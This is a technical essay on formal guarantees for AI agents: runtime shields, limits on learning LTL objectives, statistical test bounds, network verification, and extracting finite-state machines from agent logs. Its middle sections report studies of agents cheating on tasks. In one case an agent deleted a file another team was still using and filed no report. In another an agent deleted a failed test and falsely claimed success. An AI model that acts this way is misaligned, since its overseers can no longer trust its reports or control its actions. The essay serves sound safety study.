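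Suppose $x$ was 5 at the last step and is 10 now. The output must be greater than 9 and no greater than 10, so if the agent proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10. When several corrections are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to the agent's proposal. In tests on 13 specifications, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a corrected value.

Křetínský and colleagues note that other methods for this logic repeatedly call an LTL synthesis tool while they refine the problem, so faster LTL tools help here too.

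A single controller can be a useful shield in this setting because it fixes only which comparisons hold. If the controller requires $y>9$, the agent can still choose 12 or 5,000. This shield is more intrusive than one based on the winning region, since it also blocks safe values that satisfy a different combination of comparisons. But Rodríguez and colleagues say that a winning region takes longer to compute and is harder to interpret. They name bounded synthesis as one way to find the controller, so a small machine could set the general course of action while a learned agent chooses the details.

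MENTOR handles values more simply, by copying its rules for each name or route and checking amounts separately from the game. The template therefore can't plan ahead about amounts. If a trip's flight and hotel must cost at most €1,000 in total, the template wouldn't warn the agent against spending €950 on the flight.

Spending limits also require the shield to keep running totals. For a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, Ray uses a separate counter for every recipient and day. The gate can start a counter for each new recipient, so the engineer doesn't need to list recipients in advance. Such a gate doesn't have a fixed, finite set of states, so the number of Mealy machine states isn't a useful measure of its size.

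A limited literature search found no agent system that uses state-minimal bounded synthesis, which looks for the correct controller with the fewest states. MENTOR instead computes its template from a game, Agent-C queries a solver about each call, and Sapien translates regular expressions into an automaton.

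## What can be proved about a policy learned from rewards or data?

A shield's guarantee covers only the rules it enforces. For everything else, such as which refunds an agent approves, the owner depends on the learned policy.

A synthesised controller comes with a proof that covers every possible input sequence. Training alone doesn't supply one, because a policy can score highly on its training inputs and still behave in almost any way on others. A trained policy may still satisfy a property such as "this agent never pays twice", but someone has to establish that separately.

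### Which formulas a learner can guarantee

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples known in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves which LTL formulas allow such a guarantee.

The environment is modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The environment isn't an opponent, as it is in synthesis, but the agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it can only try actions and observe what happens. The best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

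A formula is learnable if a single algorithm works in every environment of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it uses must also stay below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of actions. This requirement is already weaker than that of synthesis, because the policy may violate the formula in some runs and the algorithm may occasionally return a bad policy.

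Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. "The agent pays no invoice twice in its first 1,000 steps" has a finite horizon, but "the agent never pays an invoice twice" doesn't, because the first violation could come at any step. "Every accepted refund is eventually paid" doesn't have one either. Giving each refund a deadline makes this a safety property, but its horizon is still infinite because a refund could be accepted at any step.

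### Two environments that differ in one rare transition

The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart without seeing a rare event. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in state $g$ and has two actions. Once it enters state $h$ or $q$, it stays there forever.

| Environment | Action $a_1$ in state $g$ | Action $a_2$ in state $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | To $h$ with probability $p$, otherwise stay | To $q$ with probability $p$, otherwise stay |
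| Second | To $q$ with probability $p$, otherwise stay | To $h$ with probability $p$, otherwise stay |

The formula is $\Diamond h$, "eventually reach $h$". In the first environment, an agent that always chooses $a_1$ reaches $h$ with probability 1, however small $p$ is. An agent that always chooses $a_2$ ends up in $q$. In the second environment, the outcomes are reversed.

Suppose the learner takes $N$ samples. With probability at least $(1-p)^N$, none of them includes a transition out of $g$. The samples then do not distinguish the two environments, so the learner has to choose a policy without information about which one it is in.

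No policy is good in both. Any run eventually leaves $g$, and the action the agent chose at that step leads to $h$ in one environment and to $q$ in the other. A policy's chances of reaching $h$ in the two environments therefore add up to one. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the policy can be nearly optimal in at most one of them. So in at least one environment, the learner fails with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

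$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 5\%$, this is about $2.3/p$. The learner needs at least 2,302 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever $p$ is, so no bound that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be large enough for every $p$.

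The same pair works for the safety property $\Box\neg q$, "never reach $q$". Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula with an infinite horizon. For any such formula, some trace repeats the same steps forever, but a detour at any time would change whether the formula holds. They build a pair of environments in which a rare transition determines whether the trace keeps repeating or takes the detour.

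With a finite horizon, a transition too rare for a learner to notice has little effect on the probability of satisfying the formula. If the formula is "reach $h$ within ten steps" and $p$ is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of about one in 100,000. A learner that picks the wrong action therefore has a success probability within any reasonable $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's.

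Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As $p$ fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy, so a user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell when to stop training.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every unknown environment. Its argument applies to anything that learns from samples, not only neural networks, and it doesn't imply that a particular trained policy is bad. Synthesis avoids the problem by starting from a description of what the environment can do. If that description omits the transition to $q$, a synthesised controller can fail too.

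Many rules also don't depend on unknown probabilities. A controller can avoid paying an invoice twice in any environment by keeping a list of the invoices it has paid, and proving this requires no samples.

### Adding a fact about the environment

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) accept this result but argue that the numbers of states and actions do not fully measure an environment's complexity. They add a measure of how quickly the environment's long-run behaviour becomes visible.

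Once the policy is fixed, a run eventually settles, with probability 1, into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The *recurrence time* $T$ is the number of steps within which a run visits every state in such a set twice, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. An environment's $T$ is the largest value for any policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. In the pair of environments above, with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $T$ is about $3/p$, so it is longer when the transition is rarer.

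Given $T$, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It treats every action it hasn't yet tried often enough as a certain success.
2. It computes the best policy under this optimistic assumption, which steers the agent towards the actions it knows least about.
3. It follows that policy for $T$ steps, returns to the start and updates its estimates.
4. It stops when it has tried every action often enough in all the states that the policy can reach within $T$ steps.

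With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples is again polynomial, now in $T$ as well as the other quantities.

The constants are large. In one test, an agent has to visit two cells of a small grid infinitely often while avoiding a trap. The grid and the automaton for the formula together have 12 states, there are four actions, and $T$ is 19. Perez and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 5% and $\delta$ to 10%. Their formula then requires the algorithm to try each action in each state about 71 million times, which took around 40 minutes in simulation. The proof guarantees only that, with 90% probability, the policy is within 30 percentage points of the best. However, every run they observed found an optimal policy, and they suggest that far fewer samples may be enough.

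Someone also has to supply $T$. If the engineer knows the smallest non-zero transition probability $p_{\min}$ and the number of states $|S|$, Perez and colleagues give an upper limit:

$$T \leq 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log(1-p_{\min}^{|S|})}$$

For the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, this limit is about 22 billion steps, although the true value is 19. Samples alone can't establish $p_{\min}$, because a transition that nobody has seen yet might be rarer, so the guarantee depends on outside knowledge. That may be reasonable for a machine with known failure rates, but an agent that deals with customers and websites has no obvious source for such a number.

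Yang and colleagues list other ways to weaken the demand. An algorithm can report the smallest $\varepsilon$ it achieved, but this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Or the engineer can replace LTL with a similar logic in which later events count for less, but "always" then loses its literal meaning.

### What a clean test record establishes

The owner of a trained policy can test it without knowing how it learned. Suppose each run independently has the same unknown probability $v$ of violating the specification. The chance of $n$ runs without a violation is then $(1-v)^n$, which is below 5% if $v$ is greater than about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After $n$ runs without a violation, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that $v$ is at most about $3/n$.

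To bound the rate at one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run contains a violation, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. These are strong results for many products, but an agent that handles a million refunds a year could make 100 wrong payments in that year and still meet a bound of one in 10,000. More clean runs lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

The bound also covers only runs of the length tested. If every test ends after 50 tool calls, the agent might still break the rule on the 51st.

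The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives current examples of compliance known only as a frequency. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

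Such rates help a buyer choose between models, because the differences are large, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a model will cheat in a particular job. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Five runs of one scenario are not five independent samples of the tasks an agent might face. Even an agent that did not cheat in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in about a tenth of all scenarios.

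### When tests differ from use

The $3/n$ rule requires test runs from the same distribution as actual use, and small changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the basic prompt and 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating, though four models cheated more when warned.

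A small experiment by Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, produced an even larger change. Astra, an OpenAI model, was supposed to play chess using its own ability, but used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the engine in none of five runs. The definition clearly made a difference, but five runs only show that the new rate is probably below about 45%.

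A tester can reduce this problem by sampling real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and announced that it had converted the tests. But a sample of real sessions describes only past use. If an attacker chooses the inputs, a low rate in ordinary sessions gives no protection, because the attacker can search for a rare input that causes a violation and send it repeatedly.

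Counting clean runs also requires checking each run correctly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that people or language models usually do this checking, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in the test tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for any others.

Finding unplanned cheating is harder. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's benchmark HackBench, which contains 169 agent logs with an average of 264 commands each. Typically only one command in a log is part of the cheating, and models have to identify the exact commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. If a checker misses half of all violations, the tester needs twice as many apparently clean runs to get the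 same bound.

### Verifying the network after training

The strongest objection to relying on frequencies is that a trained network is a fixed mathematical function with known parameters. An engineer can therefore analyse it directly, just as a model checker can verify a controller that a language model wrote. It would then not matter whether the policy came from training.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach for robots. It distinguishes model checking from falsification, which only searches for a violation and proves nothing if it finds none. It also notes that deep neural networks are hard to analyse with traditional formal methods.

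Policies with memory are particularly difficult to verify. A recurrent network reads one observation at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Whether it acts safely in a given situation may depend on this hidden state, so verification requires knowing which hidden states can occur there. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that computing the exact share of these states that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula.

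Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates this share instead:

1. During training, it records which hidden states occur in each situation.
2. It trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that could occur there.
3. For the situation of interest, it generates random hidden states and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each of these and counts the forbidden actions.

A statistical bound then combines the classifier's error with the sampling error. These are the results with a million random hidden states per check and 99% confidence:

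| Task | Numbers in hidden state | Estimated violations | Margin of error | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 1.43%, after 216 seconds |
| Navigation, 8×8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 13.01%, after 1,051 seconds |
| Navigation, 16×16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 points | No answer after 45 minutes |
| Two agents pushing a box, 10×10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points | Not applicable |
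| Two agents pushing a box, 20×20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points | Not applicable |

A violation is an action that leads to a collision in the navigation task, or a failure to push when both agents are in front of the box in the other task. Each estimate took less than a twentieth of a second. The exact calculation used the same kind of classifier, and its results closely matched the estimates on the two small grids, which is good evidence that the sampling works.

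The classifier is essential because most random hidden states can't arise in any real run. Without it, the estimate for the 4×4 grid rose to 23.87%.

RNN-ProVe can reveal failures that an average score hides, but it doesn't prove that a policy is safe. For the 16×16 grid, the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero or more than 3%. The method also gives equal weight to every hidden state the classifier accepts, however rarely it occurs, so the result isn't the violation rate an owner would see in use. The classifier learns from histories seen in training, so it may wrongly exclude others. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well training covered the possible histories.

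Rare violations are hard to measure this way. Reducing the margin of error to one in 10,000 at 99% confidence would take more than 260 million accepted hidden states for each situation, as well as a classifier with an error rate below one in 10,000.

### What blocks a proof for large language models

A large language model is far larger than the networks in these tests. The exact calculation failed with 12 numbers in the hidden state, and RNN-ProVe's largest test had 32, while a language model stores a large amount of information about every token it has read. RNN-ProVe also checks one action in one situation at a time, in a world with a short list of possible observations, but an agent that reads email can receive any text.

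Even so, this is a limit of scale. A language model that always picks its most probable token, and whose input is limited to a fixed length of text, is a finite-state machine whose state is its current input. In principle, a model checker could examine every state, but with 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of only 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts. Better methods might prove useful properties without listing every text, and the learnability theorem does not rule this out.

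Language models usually give every possible next token a positive probability, and the software picks one at random. Unless something removes the forbidden choices, the agent can produce almost any tool call with some tiny probability. The claim "the agent never pays twice" is then false, and a perfect verifier would report a violation. An engineer could still try to prove that a second payment is very unlikely, or use a shield to block it.

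Faster computers wouldn't close other gaps. A finite sample from an unknown environment can't guarantee nearly optimal behaviour over an infinite horizon unless the engineer adds an assumption such as a limit on $T$. Verifying the network doesn't remove this gap, because proving that the agent's actions have safe consequences still requires a correct model of their effects. A proof also needs exactly defined propositions, such as "the agent called the payment tool twice for invoice 7". "The agent misled the customer" has no exact definition, and if a labeller decides whether it is true, the proof is about the labeller's verdicts.

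A shield can enforce many rules about tool calls whatever the network does, so the owner doesn't have to wait until large models can be verified. The lack of a proof matters most for conduct that nobody has defined exactly, such as honesty towards customers. For such conduct, measured frequencies will probably remain the main evidence.

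## Can a learned policy be converted into a small machine and audited in that form?

So far, direct verification works only for small neural networks. An engineer can instead observe a learned policy and build a finite-state machine that imitates it. This is called extraction. The auditor then examines the machine.

An auditor's proof about the machine covers the deployed system only if the owner replaces the network with the machine. The proof then holds even if the machine imitates the network badly, although the machine may do the job worse. If the owner keeps running the network and uses the machine only as a description of it, the proof doesn't cover the network, which might still pay an invoice twice in a situation where the machine would not.

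### Replacing the policy

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for replacement called LEXPOP. It handles tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation and therefore needs a memory. The engineer already has a complete model of the environment, including all probabilities, but the model may be too large for existing tools to compute a good policy from it. LEXPOP has three steps:

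1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network in simulation.
2. An extraction method builds a controller from over a million recorded steps of the network's behaviour.
3. Storm, a model checker for systems with probabilities, combines the controller with the model of the environment and calculates how well the controller performs.

The controller is a Mealy machine with random choices. Its memory state and the current observation determine the probability of each action and of each next memory state.

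Hudák and colleagues tried two extraction methods. One of them, Alergia, is a 1994 algorithm that arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the network's behaviour after each. If the network behaves like a finite-state machine, Alergia's result converges to that machine as the data grows.

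The other method trains a second network, whose memory has only a fixed number of possible states, to imitate the first. The engineer then runs the second network on every combination of memory state and observation and records the results in a table. This method has no convergence guarantee, but the engineer can choose the maximum number of memory states, which was three in the main experiments.

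These are the probabilities of reaching the goal in three of the seven tasks, averaged over ten training runs. SAYNT is an existing tool that computes a controller directly from the model:

| Task | Possible observations | Network (estimated) | Alergia | Second network, 3 states | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept-16 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6 states) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 states) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
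| drone-2-8-1 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 states) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Extraction reduced performance by at most three percentage points in these tasks, and the extracted controllers were much better than SAYNT's. On a smaller task, rocks-16, SAYNT's controller was clearly better than the network and both extracted controllers. If a direct method can handle the model, training a network and extracting a controller from it may give a worse result.

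A controller with three memory states can still be far too large to read. In evade-n17, its table has about 474,000 rows, one for each combination of memory state and observation. We also can't learn much about the task from the number of states, because the engineers set three as the limit. Keeping the number low does speed up model checking, though. Verification took up to six times as long with Alergia's controllers.

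Storm calculates a probability and does not prove that the controller always satisfies a specification. The evade-n17 controller, for example, fails about one time in six. A model checker could also check a rule such as "never enter this area", but a controller that chooses actions at random breaks the rule if it gives even a tiny probability to one that leads there. The engineer can set that probability to zero in the table and verify the controller again, which is much easier than correcting a neural network.

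Hudák and colleagues also consider an engineer who doesn't know which of many models is right. One task, avoid-large, has 7,056 candidate models. After each extraction, a tool finds the candidate where the controller performs worst and adds it to the training set. Extraction lost more performance here, and the loss grew as the network improved. When the researchers let the second network use continuous memory instead of a few discrete states, it matched the original. The memory limit therefore caused the loss, so a small machine may be unable to hold information that a good policy uses.

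All these tasks come with a complete model and a finite list of observations. A refund agent that reads emails has neither, so LEXPOP can't produce a verified replacement for it.

### Describing an agent from its logs

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly extracted machines to describe the agents' behaviour. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did this for twelve public datasets, including some on coding, web browsing and customer service. Their method turns each message in a log into an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. It arranges the runs in a tree, as Alergia does, but merges all nodes that follow the same activity. Finally, it deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of a state.

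The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states. This might suggest that the agents behave in a simple way, but the method fixes the number of states in advance. Cho and colleagues prove that if the log contains a set $\mathcal{A}$ of activities, the machine's set of states $Q$ satisfies

$$|Q| = |\mathcal{A}| + 1$$

Each machine has one state for each activity and one for the start. The datasets have between 6 and 42 activities, so the machines have between 7 and 43 states. A refund agent with the activities "look up order", "check identity", "pay" and "confirm" would get a machine with five states whether it behaved carefully or recklessly.

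Suppose this agent handles 1,000 refunds and pays twice in a row in one of them. The transition from "pay" to "confirm" occurs 1,000 times, but the transition from "pay" to "pay" occurs once, so the method deletes it. An auditor reading the machine would conclude that a confirmation follows every payment. Replaying the faulty run would reveal the problem, because the machine has no transition for the second payment. If two runs had contained a double payment, the machine would keep the "pay" to "pay" transition as a loop, which allows any number of payments in a row.

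The machine's state records only the latest activity, so its predictions of the next one are almost identical to those of a bigram model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. An auditor can use the machine to see whether an identity check comes directly before every payment in the log, but not whether the agent paid the same invoice twice with other activities in between.

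Cho and colleagues had more success predicting which runs would fail. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring runs by how well they fit the machine also gave 0.5. They then trained a classifier on more detailed features, such as how often a run visits each state, how many errors occur there and how unusual the run's transitions are. The classifier reached 0.941 on customer service tasks for a telecoms company and 0.799 on a set of coding tasks.

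The machine is therefore a useful way to organise a log, but these scores measure how well failure can be predicted and do not prove that a run is safe. The choice of measure also matters. An early-warning monitor for the coding tasks scored 0.904 on F1, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

The machines differ little between language models. Cho and colleagues built one from the customer service runs of four models, and it could replay the runs of each, which is partly expected because all four contributed to it. A machine built from only one model's runs provides a better test. On average, such a machine could replay 96–99% of another model's run before meeting a missing transition. The tools and tasks seem to shape these machines more than the choice of model does, so an auditor would learn little from them about which model to trust.

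### What Alergia adds to the description

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia to describe an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories. Alergia then learns a Markov chain, a machine whose transitions have probabilities, from 20 runs on each computer.

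Alergia can create several states for the same category if the agent behaves differently after each. The number of states therefore partly reflects the agent's behaviour, unlike in Cho and colleagues' method. On their web-browsing dataset, WebArena, Alergia produced 149 states and their method produced 25, which suggests that the agents' next step there depends on more than the latest activity. But Alergia's count also depends on the categories, the amount of data and the statistical test.

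In one of the break-in scenarios, the agent could run any command as an administrator without a password. After discovering this, it took control at once in 30% of cases and kept exploring first in the rest. An auditor would struggle to see this pattern in separate logs. However, if the agent reached this point once in each of the 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure would be about 12% to 54%. All observed paths in this scenario led to success, but 20 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

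There is some evidence that the chains capture useful knowledge. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to suggest one step at a time to Ministral 14B, a much smaller model than the one that had produced the runs. With these suggestions, Ministral broke into the computers in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without them.

The researchers reduced two chains from 57 and 41 states to seven each to make them easier for people to read. One reduction keeps only the shortest paths to success, and the other drops less likely transitions and merges loops. These are reasonable ways to explain how the agent succeeds, but they can remove the rare or failed behaviour that matters most in an audit. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people understand the chains, and they leave formal verification to future work.

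### The smallest machine for a sample

Bounded synthesis looks for the smallest machine that behaves correctly for every input sequence. An extraction method could instead look for the smallest machine that reproduces every recorded run. The two machines can differ whenever the recorded runs leave out a situation that matters.

Suppose the three-state arbiter from earlier sections is in use, and no trace in its log contains simultaneous requests. The arbiter then always grants a request in the same step. A machine with one state reproduces the whole log:

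| Requests at this step | Grant |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| client 1 only | $g_1$ |
| client 2 only | $g_2$ |
| both | not in the log |

Whatever the extraction method puts in the last row, the resulting machine violates the specification, because no one-state machine satisfies it. The smallest machine for the log is therefore incorrect, although the arbiter that produced the log is correct.

A faulty arbiter that issues both grants whenever both clients make a request could have produced the same log. Model-checking the extracted machine would find a violation in either case, so the auditor couldn't tell which arbiter was in use.

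In synthesis, an engineer who wants to rule out simultaneous requests must write that assumption into the specification, where an auditor can read and question it. But when a machine is extracted from a log, the same assumption can enter through the logged data without anyone noticing.

The size of the smallest machine that fits a log is still useful as a lower limit on the number of states in the policy. A deterministic finite-state policy reproduces its own log, so it has at least as many states as that machine. Adding runs to the log can raise this limit but never lower it. If the extracted machine has fewer states than the minimum that bounded synthesis has proved for the specification, it must violate the specification. Either the log is missing some behaviour or the policy itself violates the specification.

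The same problem arises when engineers infer the specification from examples. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) merge a few successful runs into a graph and treat a step as essential if every path to the end passes through it. Given three successful runs of an agent that operates a code editor, their system correctly classified 25 further runs as passes or failures. But a loading screen would count as essential if it happened to appear in all three examples. The system also allows extra steps between the essential ones, so it would accept a run that made a second payment.

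### What more runs can settle

A larger log helps, but it may never be enough to determine what an agent can do. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. In Gold's setting, a learner sees examples of permitted behaviour one at a time and guesses the full set of permitted behaviours after each. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner that sees only permitted examples can succeed for every set that a finite automaton can describe.

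An agent that retries failed calls illustrates the reason. Suppose its retry limit may be any finite number, or it may have no limit. If the log shows only runs with at most one retry for long enough, a successful learner must guess that the limit is one. Runs with two retries could then appear until the learner guesses two, and so on. If the agent has no limit, this can continue forever, so the learner never settles on the right answer.

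A deterministic Mealy machine is easier to learn because each run also rules out every other output for the same inputs. If every finite input sequence eventually appears in the log, the smallest machine that fits the log will at some point behave exactly like the policy. But the auditor can't tell from the log when this has happened unless they know an upper limit on the policy's number of states.

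Alergia avoids Gold's result by assuming that the runs are random samples. If a continuation never appears, this is then evidence that it is rare, though not that it is impossible. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to observe all transitions of a certain frequency. If there are $r$ transitions, each appears in a run with probability at least $p$, and the chance of missing any should be at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

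$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For the coding agent's 51 transitions, with $p$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run in a million, it gives about 6.9 million.

Even for a fixed log, finding the smallest machine that fits is hard. Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that finding a smallest automaton for given examples is NP-hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that deciding whether any machine of a given size fits the data is NP-complete, even if the data is a single run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. This result covers Mealy machines.

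They build on a proof that turns a graph-colouring problem into a set of examples. The problem is to colour the points of a graph with $K$ colours so that linked points differ. Each example is a point followed by one of its links, and the two examples that share a link have different labels. Linked points must therefore lead to different states, so the states act as colours. An automaton with $K+1$ states fits the examples exactly when $K$ colours are enough.

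For logs with several runs, Dumitru and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is within any fixed power of the minimum. Fitting a log is still much easier in the worst case than LTL synthesis, because the log is finite and already written out. But none of the extraction methods described above proves that its machine is the smallest that fits its data.

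### Choosing the inputs

An auditor who can run the policy can test simultaneous requests without waiting for them to appear in a log. Angluin's algorithm L\*, which the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain with proofs, chooses its own inputs and uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target automaton accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is exactly right and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it differs from the target.

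With these queries, L\* finds the smallest automaton that behaves exactly like the target. If this automaton has $m$ states, the algorithm needs at most $m$ equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries is polynomial in $m$, the number of possible inputs and the length of the longest counterexample. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm can obtain the examples it needs through queries.

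For a Mealy machine, a membership query means running the machine and recording its outputs. Applied to the three-state arbiter, the method could work like this:

1. The learner tries each of the four possible inputs from the start. When both clients make a request, client 1 gets the grant.
2. It tries every sequence of two inputs. After simultaneous requests, the arbiter grants client 2 whatever comes next, even if nobody makes a request. It didn't do this at the start, so the learner adds a second state.
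3. It explores from the second state in the same way and finds a third, in which the arbiter always grants client 1.
4. Every input from the third state leads to behaviour the learner has already seen, so it proposes a machine with three states.

This takes 52 runs of at most four steps each. The proposed machine is correct, but the learner still needs an equivalence query to establish that.

Nobody can answer that query directly for a large neural network. In *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines*, van Heerdt (2014) notes that standard conformance tests can approximate it. They give certainty only if the tester knows a limit on the number of states, and for a large network any known limit is far too high to be useful. Random tests can only bound how often the machine and the policy differ, just as test runs without violations can only bound the violation rate.

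The method also requires a policy that responds to the same inputs in the same way and that the tester can reset after each run. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, and an agent that has paid a real invoice can't undo the payment by restarting. An auditor would need a test environment, fixed settings and a short list of possible inputs.

If the machine will replace the policy, the engineer only needs to model-check the machine against the specification and can skip the equivalence query. If the policy will stay in use and the model checker finds that the machine breaks a safety property, the engineer can run the policy on the same inputs. If the policy makes the same mistake, the engineer has found a real fault in it. If it doesn't, the extraction was inaccurate, and the policy's run can help correct the machine. An extracted machine can lead an auditor to faults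 in the policy, but a clean result doesn't rule them out.

An owner who wants to keep the network could also use the extracted machine as a shield. The agent's runs would then stay within the machine's behaviour, so a safety property proved for the machine would also hold for the deployed system. For this to work, the machine would have to allow every message users and tools might send, since the shield can't block those, and the shield would have to identify each activity correctly.

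Used as shields, Cho and colleagues' machines would probably block little ordinary behaviour, because new runs got on average at least 99.7% of the way through before needing a transition the machine lacked. But because the machines have one state per activity, they can enforce only rules about which activity may directly follow another. An engineer would still have to write a rule against paying the same invoice twice and add the memory it needs.
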